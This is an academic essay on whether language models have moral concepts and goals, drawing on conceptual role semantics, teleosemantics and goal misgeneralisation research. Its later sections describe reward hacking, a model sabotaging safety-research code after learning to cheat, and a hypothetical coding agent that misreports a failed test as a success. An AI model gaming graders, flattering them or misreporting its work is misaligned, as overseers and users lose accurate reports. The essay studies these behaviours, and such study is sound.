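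Within a single conversation, current models can answer for their inferences to a considerable extent. They can give reasons, recognise that two claims conflict and withdraw a claim when someone points out an error, though they also sometimes give in to a user who offers no reason. So during a task, a user can reasonably expect a coding agent to stand by its report, and complain if the report is misleading.

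Saying that the model values honesty is a stronger claim, because a value lasts beyond one task. Someone would have to keep a record of what the model had said across many conversations, and its failures would have to affect what it did later. Developers could do some of this by keeping logs and retraining the model when it misleads people. Doing so should not relieve them of responsibility, though they might claim it did if the model counted as the party that answers for a misleading report.

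## If a concept is its causal role, can a model have a moral concept without the motive?

Conceptual role semantics, the view of the American philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block, identifies a concept by its place in sequences of causes and effects. For example, a line in a test log may lead a coding agent to conclude that its report is misleading, and that conclusion may lead it to change the report. If a model has thoughts about honesty, they have causes and effects like these even when nobody holds the model accountable for what it says.

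### From perception to action

Thoughts have many effects that have nothing to do with their meaning. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) illustrates this by comparing conceptual role to the culinary role of herring. Herring affect what they eat and what eats them, but their culinary role includes only what bears on human dining. Similarly, a conceptual role includes only what bears on inference, decision and the like. For example, suppose a thinker accepts that if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal. If she has the concept IF, learning that Felix is a cat will tend to make her conclude that he is an animal, and learning that he is not an animal will tend to make her conclude that he is not a cat.

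On Block's account, a concept's role runs from sensory input through reasoning to behaviour. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) adds that the role also includes the steps a thinker would take in other circumstances. In a passage that Block quotes, Harman likewise holds that a concept is DANGER partly because thoughts containing it affect action in certain ways. Someone could list the dangers of cliffs and still lack part of DANGER if judging an edge to be dangerous never affected where she walked. The judgement need not make her step back, though, since a climber who enjoys risk might walk towards the edge because it is dangerous.

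Harman and Block disagree about whether a concept's role extends outside the thinker. Suppose another planet's pools contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. If your trousers caught fire here and your exact double's caught fire there, you would both jump into the nearest pool. The same internal role explains both jumps, although only you are thinking about water. Block therefore divides meaning into two factors, a conceptual role inside the thinker and a separate relation to things outside. Harman uses only one, a role that extends into the world. Block suspects the difference may be merely verbal, because Harman's roles, if limited to what happens inside the body, are the same as Block's. The internal factor matters more for questions about motive, because it explains what the thinker does next.

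### What it takes to have AND

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke tried to state such roles exactly in his 1992 book *A Study of Concepts*. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets out the standard form of his accounts, which is roughly this:

F = the one concept C such that a thinker has C if and only if she meets condition A(C)

If the condition itself relied on the concept F, the account would be circular. The easiest example is AND. Take an unknown symbol ★ in someone's thinking. It expresses AND if she finds three kinds of step compelling because of their form:

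1. from p and q, to p ★ q
2. from p ★ q, to p
3. from p ★ q, to q

She must also find them *primitively* compelling, meaning that she has not derived them from other premises or principles and need not treat their correctness as depending on anything else. Someone who accepts "It is raining" and "The shop is shut" doesn't need a further reason to accept "It is raining and the shop is shut".

The three steps also determine what ★ means. If p and q are both true, p ★ q must be true, or the first step would lead from truths to a falsehood. If p is false, p ★ q must be false, or the second step would lead from a truth to a falsehood. The same is true of q and the third step. Only the truth table for "and" meets all three conditions.

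A language model can make these steps, but it is less clear what finding them compelling would mean for a model. Ludwig points out that Peacocke's definition explains "primitively" but not "compelling". A reasonable substitute would be that the model takes the steps without intermediate reasoning, even with nonsense sentences, where it could not have memorised the answer. HONEST is harder, because nobody has a short list of steps that everyone with the concept must take. One candidate is the step from "She told him something she believed false so that he would believe it" to "She was not honest with him".

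### Can text teach a role?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that language models have probably learned important parts of many conceptual roles. One of their examples is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. A model that has learned how stamps, payment, letters and delivery are related has acquired part of the role of STAMP, even if it has never seen one.

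Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such connections because people's conceptual roles produced the text, just as measurements of the moon can reveal a theory of gravity because gravity produced its movements. But a model doesn't always recover the cause. Vafa and colleagues' network learned to predict orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's law. Piantadosi and Hill treat the question as empirical, and hold that the only way to answer it is to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another.

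Much of the evidence they cite concerns the geometry of word vectors, or embeddings. Such vectors can place things on a scale from safe to dangerous, for example. Researchers have also lined up the vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without a list of matching words. The usual measure of how similar two vectors a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

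Similarity between word vectors is not yet an inferential role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates cosine similarity with the word "age", which scores higher with "epoch" than with "coffee". This measure is symmetric, whereas inferences have a direction. We can infer "red" from "scarlet" but not "scarlet" from "red". The measure also fails to distinguish support from exclusion. "Honest" and "dishonest" rule each other out, but their vectors may well be close because the words appear in many of the same contexts.

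Piantadosi and Hill also cite tasks that require a model to use several concepts together, such as answering factual questions and solving quantitative problems. These tasks are better evidence, since the model must get from one thought to another. Millière and Buckner still doubt that correlations learned from predicting words amount to the roles Block had in mind. They add that language models have neither sensory inputs nor behavioural outputs in any straightforward sense. This seems right about a base model that only continues text, but it is less convincing about a coding agent, which reads error messages, runs commands and can delete a user's files.

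*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes the more sweeping objection that words need the right kind of intentions behind them, and that relations between concepts cannot replace those intentions. Piantadosi and Hill think models probably plan what they say in some implicit way, but concede that the models of 2022 knew too little about the goals and desires behind people's use of words. That is a serious gap when the concept is a moral one.

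### Moral judgements before post-training

Hartry Field proposed a version of the theory that defines roles by conditional probability. As Block explains it, two sentences have the same role if they are equally probable for the thinker given any other sentence. A recent experiment on base models relies on a similar quantity. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked whether models have moral concepts before anyone trains them to behave well. They used Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that searches for a set of moral verdicts that support one another.

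In a typical item, someone has fed a neighbour's dog expired meat, and the algorithm must label as true or false the claim that this was clearly wrong. It starts with a few random labels. Then it repeatedly proposes a new or changed label, resolves any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the overall score rises:

score = Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | caseᵢ, all the other labelled cases) − a penalty for contradictions

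The probabilities come from the model, and the calculation uses no human verdicts. Suppose that, given the other labels, the model assigns "true" a probability of 0.8 for the expired meat. "True" then adds −0.22 to the score and "false" adds −1.61, so the algorithm chooses "true" unless doing so makes the other labels much less predictable.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested four open base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One set of cases consisted of 2,024 drawn from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements by crowd workers. For every model, the algorithm's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the post-trained chat versions agreed less often, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance.

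They also sampled from ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 short scenarios. On everyday moral cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67 to 96 per cent for Mistral 7B. On cases about duties and justice, Llama improved from about 58 to 80 per cent. The gains were much smaller when the models had to say which of two experiences was more pleasant; Llama improved from 52 to 60 per cent.

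Since the algorithm used no human labels, whatever it drew on was already in the base models. Yu and colleagues had found moral directions in the activations of such models. The new result suggests that the models' moral verdicts are also consistent with one another across many cases, which is closer to a conceptual role. The result calls for caution because ETHICS had been public since 2020 and the models' training data may have included parts of it. The verdicts might also reflect the concept WHAT MOST PEOPLE CALL WRONG instead of WRONG. Comparing them with the human labels can't show which, because the labels record what people called wrong.

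A third test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 sentences, such as "Women have the right to equal pay". The base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0 per cent of cases and the chat models in 9.9 per cent, but the algorithm reduced this to 4.1 per cent. All the models made fewer errors when the sentence said that people "should have" the right. Some of the supposed errors may therefore have been accurate descriptions of a world in which people lack these rights. If so, the models were distinguishing what is from what ought to be, which is part of having the concept OUGHT.

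The algorithm scores only steps from one verdict to another, not steps from a verdict to an action. Alizadeh and colleagues built the link to behaviour separately, by training a reward model on the algorithm's labels and using it to train an assistant. This assistant's answers won 71.7 per cent of comparisons with those of an assistant trained from human labels. But the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the assistant to raise those scores, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant's own moral judgements came to guide what it wrote.

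### A new concept after every update?

If a concept is a causal role, we need to know which of a thinker's transitions belong to the role. Suppose they all do, and a small fine-tuning stops a model from inferring that a surprise party is dishonest because the guests keep a secret. The role of HONEST has then changed, so the model has a new concept. Connected concepts, such as PROMISE and FRIEND, have changed too, along with the concepts connected to those. The model's developers then can't compare how much the old and new versions value honesty, because the two versions have no concept of honesty in common.

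This is again the problem that meaning holism poses for conceptual role semantics. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore say that holism would mean no two people ever shared a belief and nobody could ever change their mind.

They also argue from how concepts combine. What "brown cow" means depends only on what "brown" and "cow" mean and how the phrase puts them together. But someone who learns that an animal is a brown cow may infer that it is dangerous, without thinking that brown things or cows are generally dangerous. That inference is part of the role of "brown cow" but doesn't come from the roles of the two words. So if meanings combine in this way and roles do not, meanings are not roles. Similarly, a model might expect honest feedback to hurt without expecting this of feedback or honesty in general. That expectation may be correct, but it is surely not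 part of what "honest feedback" means.

Peacocke's approach avoids both problems by making possession of a concept depend on only some steps. A thinker has AND if she finds the three steps primitively compelling, whatever else she believes about rain and shops. If having HONEST requires the step from a deliberate lie to "not honest" but not the step about surprise parties, the fine-tuned model has kept the concept. But it is hard to say which steps should count. Philosophers traditionally chose those that are correct in virtue of meaning alone, but since W. V. Quine's work in the 1950s many have doubted that there is a principled way to identify them.

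Block suggests choosing the transitions that explain the others, which would make the choice a matter for psychology. Researchers could look for transitions that play this explanatory role inside a model. If disabling one mechanism disrupted nearly all the model's verdicts about honesty, and disabling another disrupted only those involving parties, there would be more reason to count the first as part of the concept.

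Block's other suggestion is to stop asking whether two roles are the same and ask how similar they are. A crude measure would be:

similarity = transitions that both versions make ÷ transitions that at least one version makes

Suppose the old version makes 200 transitions involving HONEST, and fine-tuning removes four of them and adds four others. The two versions then share 196 of the 204 transitions that at least one of them makes. That is a similarity of about 0.96, which seems close enough to compare the two versions' values.

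However, suppose fine-tuning removes only the transition from "This sentence would be dishonest" to not writing the sentence. The similarity is 199/200, or 0.995. By this measure the second change is much smaller than the first, although the model now recognises dishonest sentences and writes them anyway. One could give that transition extra weight, but somebody has to decide how much. A number of philosophers would say that, for some concepts, a thinker without the transition to action does not have the concept at all.

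### From judgement to intention

These are evaluative concepts such as OUGHT and WRONG. Chrisman, in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, sketches the role that WRONG might have on the view of Simon Blackburn, another British philosopher. It includes these transitions:

- from believing that something causes unnecessary suffering to believing that it is wrong
- from believing that something is right to believing that it is not wrong
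- from believing that something is wrong to intending not to do it
- from believing that something is wrong to preferring that others not do it

A system that only labelled cases could make the first two. The other two require something like intentions and preferences.

*The nature of normativity* (Wedgwood, 2007) applies conceptual role semantics to normative concepts. On this account, the step from judging that one ought to do something to intending to do it distinguishes OUGHT from other concepts, as the three steps did for AND. Someone with no tendency to take this step lacks the concept, however well she sorts right actions from wrong ones. The tendency can fail on occasion. A man too depressed to make the phone call he thinks he ought to make still has OUGHT, just as someone who misses an obvious conclusion late at night still has AND.

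If we take the parallel with AND seriously, the step should also need no further reason. Suppose a model avoids what it judges wrong only because it wants approval and expects people to disapprove of wrongdoing. Its judgement then affects what it does only in the way a weather forecast affects whether we carry an umbrella. If it came to expect approval for a particular lie, its judgement that lying is wrong would no longer stop it from telling that lie.

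Not every conceptual role theorist would include a motive in the role. Chrisman distinguishes two claims about someone who thinks she ought to do something. One is that the thought tends to make her do it, and the other is that the thought commits her to doing it. On the second claim, whether she is inclined to act is a separate question, much as it was for Brandom. She can have the concept, feel no inclination to act, and so fail to do what the thought commits her to. The argument from concept to motive therefore works only if the role includes an actual disposition to act.

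Even then, the role doesn't determine what the motive is for. The steps for AND allow only one truth table, but the role of OUGHT doesn't restrict an agent's moral judgements in a comparable way. One agent may judge that it ought to tell users the truth and another that it ought to deceive anyone who competes with its developer, and each may go directly from judgement to intention. Wedgwood makes a related claim, that the action-guiding role of moral terms is enough to determine which properties they stand for. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003) reply in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?* that he "cannot get so much for so little". So a model could have OUGHT in Wedgwood's full sense and be strongly motivated by moral judgements that are badly mistaken.

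### The amoralist

The best-known objection to building motives into moral concepts appeals to the *amoralist*, someone who knows that it is wrong to mislead a client and does not care. She can explain why it is wrong, and she can infer that it would also be wrong for her to have an assistant mislead the client. She tells her assistant to do it anyway. The American philosopher David Brink argued in the 1980s that we can easily conceive of such a person. It is natural to say that she has the concept WRONG, since she recognizes that what she does is wrong and is indifferent to that fact.

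R. M. Hare had already suggested a reply in 1952. When an amoralist calls something wrong, she may only mean that other people call it wrong, as if she put the word in inverted commas. Michael Smith later compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a reliable way of naming colours. His perfect record doesn't settle whether he has the concept RED, because people disagree about whether having it requires being able to see red. Likewise, citing the amoralist's perfect record as proof that she has the concept WRONG assumes that motives are not part of it.

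Hare's reply does not fit every amoralist. An amoralist might argue that eating meat is seriously wrong and that nearly everyone is mistaken about it, yet eat a steak without regret. She can't be using "wrong" to mean only what others call wrong. This suggests testing whether models can reach moral conclusions that go against prevailing opinion and defend them with good arguments. The agreement with crowd workers that Alizadeh and colleagues measured does not show that models can do this.

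Wedgwood's side also has some support. When an argument convinces a good person that she has been acting wrongly, she usually becomes inclined to stop without needing a separate reason to care. We should expect this if the motive is part of the concept. Brink's side can reply that good people have a standing desire to do what is right, which the amoralist lacks. That explains the same facts, but it makes good people seem to care about rightness itself, when we might expect them to care about the client they were misleading.

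Suppose a coding agent writes in its reasoning that it ought to report a failed test and that hiding the failure would be wrong, and then reports success. In every other moral matter, too, it states the right verdict and fails to act on it, even when it has nothing to lose by acting rightly. On Wedgwood's view, the agent does not have the concept OUGHT. Its word "ought" expresses some other concept, perhaps WHAT PEOPLE SAY ONE SHOULD DO, and it is not exactly a hypocrite, because it never made the judgement its words suggest. Brink would say that the agent has OUGHT and judges sincerely, but that its judgement does not motivate it. Someone who holds that the judgement only commits the agent to acting would say that it has the concept and is breaking its commitments.

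All three would expect the agent to go on misreporting tests, and all three could recommend the same training to stop it. But Brink would say that the training had given the agent a desire to go with a concept it already had, while Wedgwood would say that it had given the agent OUGHT for the first time. On Wedgwood's account, the base models in the coherence experiment also have at most part of the concept. A base model can predict that an honest character who thinks she ought to confess will confess, but it can predict equally well that a scoundrel who thinks the same won't. Even when the character acts on her judgement, the model writing the story need not have any intention of its own.

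HONESTY differs from OUGHT here. The con artist constantly uses HONESTY to decide what to do, and he holds back a remark when he judges that it would be too honest. Like DANGER, HONESTY has effects on action as part of its role, but whether it encourages or discourages an action depends on what the thinker wants. So Wedgwood's account gives us no reason to say that the con artist lacks HONESTY. He may not judge that he ought to be honest, even if he readily says that he ought to be.

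On Wedgwood's account, a model that has HONESTY and really judges that it ought to be honest has some motive to be honest. Whether the model values honesty then depends largely on what it judges, so whether it has the evaluative concept and whether it has the value are no longer separate questions. The motive may still be weak. If the model nearly always put finishing the job ahead of honesty, it would still have OUGHT, but we would hesitate to say that it valued honesty.

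On either view, an evaluator needs more than a moral quiz. On Brink's view, a good score is evidence that the model has the concept, but whether it holds the value needs a separate test. On Wedgwood's view, the score leaves open whether the model has the concept OUGHT at all, and settling that takes the same evidence that would show that the model cares. To get this evidence, the evaluator would have to change what the model judges to be honest, keep approval and reward the same, and see whether what it writes changes too. Researchers have begun related experiments on whether models' reported preferences affect what they do.

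## Does a model trained mostly on text have goals about the world?

A model would do well on all four accounts if it sorted honest and dishonest answers as people do, explained its verdicts, answered for them when a user objected, and acted on them. One could still object that none of this makes its concept a concept of honesty. The accounts mostly describe how a thinker's states relate to one another and don't explain what connects those states to the things they are about.

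In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) press this objection with the simplest case, the concept AND. The three steps that define its role allow only one truth table. But an electrical AND-gate has the same table, because its output is at high voltage only if both of its inputs are. The table describes the concept AND only if the inputs can be true or false, and the table alone doesn't establish that they can. Block's second factor, a relation between the thinker and things outside, would fill the gap, but we would still need to explain what that relation is.

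The gap matters for goals because a goal's content determines what would satisfy it. If nothing connects a model's internal state to honesty, an honest answer satisfies that state no better than any other text with the right patterns.

### Causes and functions

Jerry Fodor held that to have a concept is to stand in the right causal relation to a property. A thinker has the concept HORSE if she has a mental symbol that horses cause in the right way, even if she believes hardly anything true about horses and draws none of the usual inferences. It is difficult to say which way is right, because a cow on a dark night can also cause the symbol. If the symbol means whatever causes it, then it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and a thinker who takes a cow for a horse in the dark has made no mistake. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog that has a neural state usually caused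 by flies and occasionally by bees.

Fodor proposed that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct ones. Cows sometimes cause the symbol for horses, but only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would still cause it. Suppose a state inside a model responds both to honest answers and to answers that graders approve. On this account, the state is about honesty if it responds to approved answers only because it responds to honest ones, and about approval if the dependence is reversed. Finding out which is true requires knowing whether the state would still respond to one kind of answer if it stopped responding to the other.

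Teleosemantics instead uses a state's history to explain what it represents. The frog's state evolved because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, so its function is to signal flies, and it misfires when a bee triggers it. Learning can also give a state a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on such theories in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) to ask whether a language model's internal states could be about anything beyond text. The final version (2026) requires that a state carry information about a thing through some causal link, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information.

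Selection does not always determine which of two things a state represents. If nearly every small, dark, moving object near the frogs' ponds was an edible insect, a state that signalled small dark objects would have fed the frogs as well as one that signalled flies. Philosophers have argued for decades about which of the two the frog's state represents. Similarly, if graders nearly always approve honest answers, it is hard to say whether a model trained on their judgments has honesty or approval as its goal.

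### From next words to rashes

In 2021, Patrick Butlin used teleosemantics to argue that language models like GPT-3 could not have our concepts of ordinary things but that chatbots could. On his account, a descriptive representation has the function of carrying information. "My skin is red" performs this function only if my skin is red, which is why that is its truth condition. A part's function depends on what the whole system is for, since the part is there to help the whole succeed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict words, so the model succeeds if it continues a text in a likely way, whether or not anyone's skin is red. Its parts therefore have the function of representing words and their statistics, not skin.

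GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions, such as who was king of England before John, but Butlin argued that it didn't need to represent Richard I to do this. It only needed to represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, which would also lead it to repeat popular misconceptions. The fact that people can use GPT-3 for tasks that concern the world doesn't show that it has goals about the world either. Those uses didn't influence how it was trained, just as using a dictionary as a doorstop doesn't influence how the publisher made it.

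By contrast, a chatbot that a health company builds to advise patients fails if it tells someone with a dangerous rash to stay at home, however natural its sentences are. To succeed, it has to keep track of the rash, so some of its states would have the function of carrying information about rashes.

Butlin uses the arthritis example, which Tyler Burge introduced in 1979, to argue that the chatbot could share the human concept of a rash without ever having seen or felt one. In Burge's version, a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh accepts his doctor's correction. Burge then imagined a community where "arthritis" also covers aches in the thigh. In that community, the same man with the same inner life would be right, and he would be thinking about a different ailment. What he thinks about therefore depends partly on how the people he defers to use the word.

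A chatbot can also defer to other speakers about what a word means. If it calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a tattoo and a user corrects it, it can stop using the word that way. Similarly, a model that counts statements that are true but misleading as honest may have the concept HONESTY but grasp it incompletely, provided it would correct its usage to match that of competent speakers. But a model that agrees to call flattery honest because one user insists is not deferring to the community, because it has moved away from the community's usage.

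Søgaard objects that models without chatbot training also meet Butlin's conditions for sharing concepts. If authors count as experts, next-word training already corrects a model whenever it uses a word differently from how they would. The objection seems right about deference. The argument for treating models with and without chatbot training differently then rests on their functions, which post-training has changed.

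### What post-training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from the *ultimate* functions that prediction serves. In post-training, graders rank answers partly by whether they are honest or true, and the truth of an answer about uranium depends on facts about uranium. Internal states that help the model answer correctly survive this training because they carry information about the world. If such a state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed to perform its function. It can therefore misrepresent the world, which a state must be able to do to count as a representation.

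Like most people, the model gets its information about uranium from text rather than direct contact. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board.

Adding a camera or a body does not solve the problem by itself. The training of CLIP, an OpenAI model, rewarded it for matching pictures with their captions, whether or not the captions were accurate. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. But the language model doesn't learn from the robot's successes and failures, so those outcomes can't give the model's states a function.

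These examples concern states that represent how things are. Goals have a different *direction of fit*. A factual representation is supposed to fit the world, whereas a goal is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention this difference and leave it for further work, but their argument extends fairly naturally to goals. If developers reward a coding agent whenever its program runs, training favours internal states that lead to working programs, and producing such programs becomes the function of those states. Looking back on the paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that training preserves some internal states of newer robot models because they help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way".

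On this account, a model trained mostly on text can have goals about the world, at least minimal ones. The same post warns that the content of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien". A state might track some feature that mattered for reward but that no human concept picks out, and a search for HONESTY or APPROVAL inside the model could then miss that state.

Cojocariu maintains in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that the model's connection to the world seems to come from its graders. The reward for an answer about uranium depends on the grader's opinion, and it follows the facts only as far as the grader is right. This doesn't rule out a function that concerns the world, since people also learn from teachers who are sometimes wrong, but it makes the content of the resulting goal less certain. Honesty can't be checked as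 simply as whether a program runs, which a computer can test without anyone's opinion.

### Does a model mean anything by "honest"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models mean anything by their words. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if their user has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is actually a piece of sports equipment, but what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Her intention can be implicit, since it is enough that her thought about the animal explains her words.

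One argument that models lack even implicit intentions is that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat is meant. Another is that similar networks can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing indicates to a network which kind of data it has. But the encoding of "bat" is the same only at the first step of processing. A transformer revises each token's vector layer by layer, so the vector for "bat" can end up quite different in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket.

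Other philosophers dispute the claim about intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. They think that getting the name from a community that uses it for Peano is enough for her to refer to him, and that a language model gets its names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that she must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she decided to call her pet aardvark Peano, she would no longer be talking about the mathematician. Koch thinks that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp does not require the intention and holds that names can pass from one user to another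 by mechanical repetition.

Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a library or a photocopier. A photocopy of a book has meaning, although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond by imagining a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. They argue that if its speakers produced text with the same statistical patterns as English, a model would learn the same weights from it, and they conclude that models respond to patterns and not to meaning. However, if "rain" meant sunshine, people would not write "umbrella" near it so often, unless "umbrella" also had a different meaning or the weather had changed. The patterns could stay the same under different meanings only if much else changed to compensate, so the example doesn't show that the patterns in real text are independent of what the words mean.

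The dispute matters less for goals than it might seem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour, so whether a model has any depends on whether its internal states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they do. A coding agent can also delete a user's files whether or not its sentences mean anything.

A model could also mean honesty by "honest" but have a different goal. The word might have its usual meaning through deference to other speakers, while an internal state that represents something else steers the model's answers.

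### Honesty or the graders' approval?

Suppose graders reward the answers they judge honest, and training produces a state that steers what the model writes. That state might be directed at honesty or at the graders' approval. Either goal would produce the same answers in most of training, but different answers in a few kinds of cases.

| Case | Goal of honesty | Goal of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Graders can check the answer and do | Gives the honest answer | Gives the honest answer |
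| Graders share a belief that the model has good evidence against | Contradicts the graders | Repeats their belief |
| The model does not know, and graders prefer confident answers | Admits that it does not know | Guesses confidently |
| The model has strong evidence that nobody will grade the answer | Gives the honest answer | Has no reason to prefer the honest answer |

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the identification of a goal as a matter of inferring it from behaviour. For two candidate goals, their rule amounts to this:

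new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | honesty) ÷ P(behaviour | approval)

Suppose the odds that a model's goal is honesty rather than approval start at 1 to 1. An answer that is equally likely under either goal multiplies the odds by 1, so even a million such answers leave them unchanged. Now suppose the model admits ignorance to graders who like confidence. If the probability of this is 0.9 given a goal of honesty and 0.2 given a goal of approval, that one answer moves the odds to 4.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a long record of good behaviour can be such weak evidence of the goal behind it.

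Under teleosemantics, a model's goals depend on which internal state its training favoured. Suppose graders reward the honest answer in 950 of 1,000 cases and a pleasing falsehood in the other 50. A state that tracked honesty would earn 950 rewards and one that tracked approval would earn 1,000, so the graders' mistakes would lead training to favour the state that tracked approval. With perfect graders, both states would earn the same rewards, and training would not favour either.

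Millière and Buckner note that designers' intentions may also give an artificial system its functions. The developers wanted honesty and used approval only to measure it. On this reading of the same history, the state's function is to produce honest answers, and a model that flatters its graders is malfunctioning. That may be reasonable, but it would not help the user, because a system can have a function and still fail to perform it.

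### Identical models with different histories

An account based on present causal role would attribute goals according to what the state responds to now and what it makes the model do. The rewards and the developers' intentions would count only as evidence. A thought experiment by Søgaard shows how far this account can diverge from one based on history. Two companies train copies of one model, the first not to be sexist and the second to be socialist, and by chance the copies end up identical. Søgaard asks whether the same output from the two models would now mean different things.

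Suppose one company pays experts to check its model's every answer for honesty, another rewards its model for whatever pleases customers, and the resulting models are identical. On a history-based account of goals, one model can still aim at honesty and the other at pleasing people, while on an account based on present role, both must have the same goal. If we attribute goals to predict what a system will do, I think the second account is better, because the two models would behave alike in every situation.

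In practice, nobody has seen what a model would do in every situation. Someone who thinks that only present causal role matters can still use the training history to estimate what the model will do in untested cases. If the graders were experts who could catch flattering falsehoods, there is less reason to expect the model to produce them later. So on either account, the training record is part of the evidence for what a goal is about, including which answers earned rewards, what the graders could check, and whether the honest answer ever differed from the one they approved.

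### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

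An agent can often get the coin without aiming at it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it kept moving right.

We can ask about this agent's minimal goal without crediting it with the concept COIN. Only the coin ever earned it a reward, so on a history-based account its steering state could have the function of reaching coins, which would mean that the agent fails at test. If we go instead by the state's present causal role, it is directed at the right-hand end, and the agent succeeds. The agent's behaviour in training fits both descriptions, as well as a third, that it runs towards a tall wall. The researchers had to test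 this third description separately before they could favour "move right".

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake only if its designers cared about the shape rather than the colour, and the training had not distinguished the two.

A few training cases that distinguish between the candidate goals can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. For honesty, such cases would be ones where the honest answer is unwelcome but a well-informed grader rewards it.

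### What language models learn from flawed rewards

Unlike the CoinRun agents, which began with no knowledge of coins, a language model has already trained on a great deal of text about honesty, flattery and cheating when post-training begins. How it generalises from a reward may therefore depend on what the rewarded behaviour resembles. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4.1, on about a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting flawed grading methods in small, harmless tasks. The models then exploited flaws in new tasks. When they could choose their grader, they also tended to prefer one who knew less. This preference makes sense if their goal is to get high marks, but is hard to explain if their goal is to do the task well. However, the models learned by imitating examples rather than by earning the flawed rewards themselves.

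In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used actual rewards to train it on tasks where the cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in other settings, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. In another version, the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both versions rewarded the same cheating, so an evaluator would have needed to see the instructions as well as the rewarded answers to predict the difference.

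## Do the preferences that models report move them to act?

A state inside a model could be about honesty, and not just about approval, without being a desire for honesty, just as a con artist can think about honesty without wanting to be honest. A desire must also dispose its holder to act. Someone who wants her report to be honest, for example, will usually correct it when she finds an error.

What someone does depends on their beliefs as well as their desires. A coding agent that wants to report honestly will mention a failed test if it trusts the log, but will run the test again if it suspects that the log is corrupt. Desires also compete. The agent may also want to finish quickly, and when a deadline is close, that desire may outweigh its desire to report honestly. An agent can therefore have a desire that it sometimes doesn't act on, but if the desire never affects anything, it is hard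 to tell whether the agent has it.

Decision theory combines these points in a rough rule:

pull towards an act = strength of the desire × (chance of the outcome with the act − chance without it)

Suppose the agent's desire that the user learn of the failure has a strength of 10. If mentioning the failure raises the chance that the user finds out from 0.1 to 0.9, the pull towards mentioning it is 8. If the user will almost certainly read the log anyway, and mentioning the failure raises the chance only from 0.90 to 0.95, the pull is 0.5, and a mild desire to keep the report short could outweigh it. So an experiment that looks for a desire in behaviour has to offer the model an act that it believes will make a difference.

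### Agency without desire

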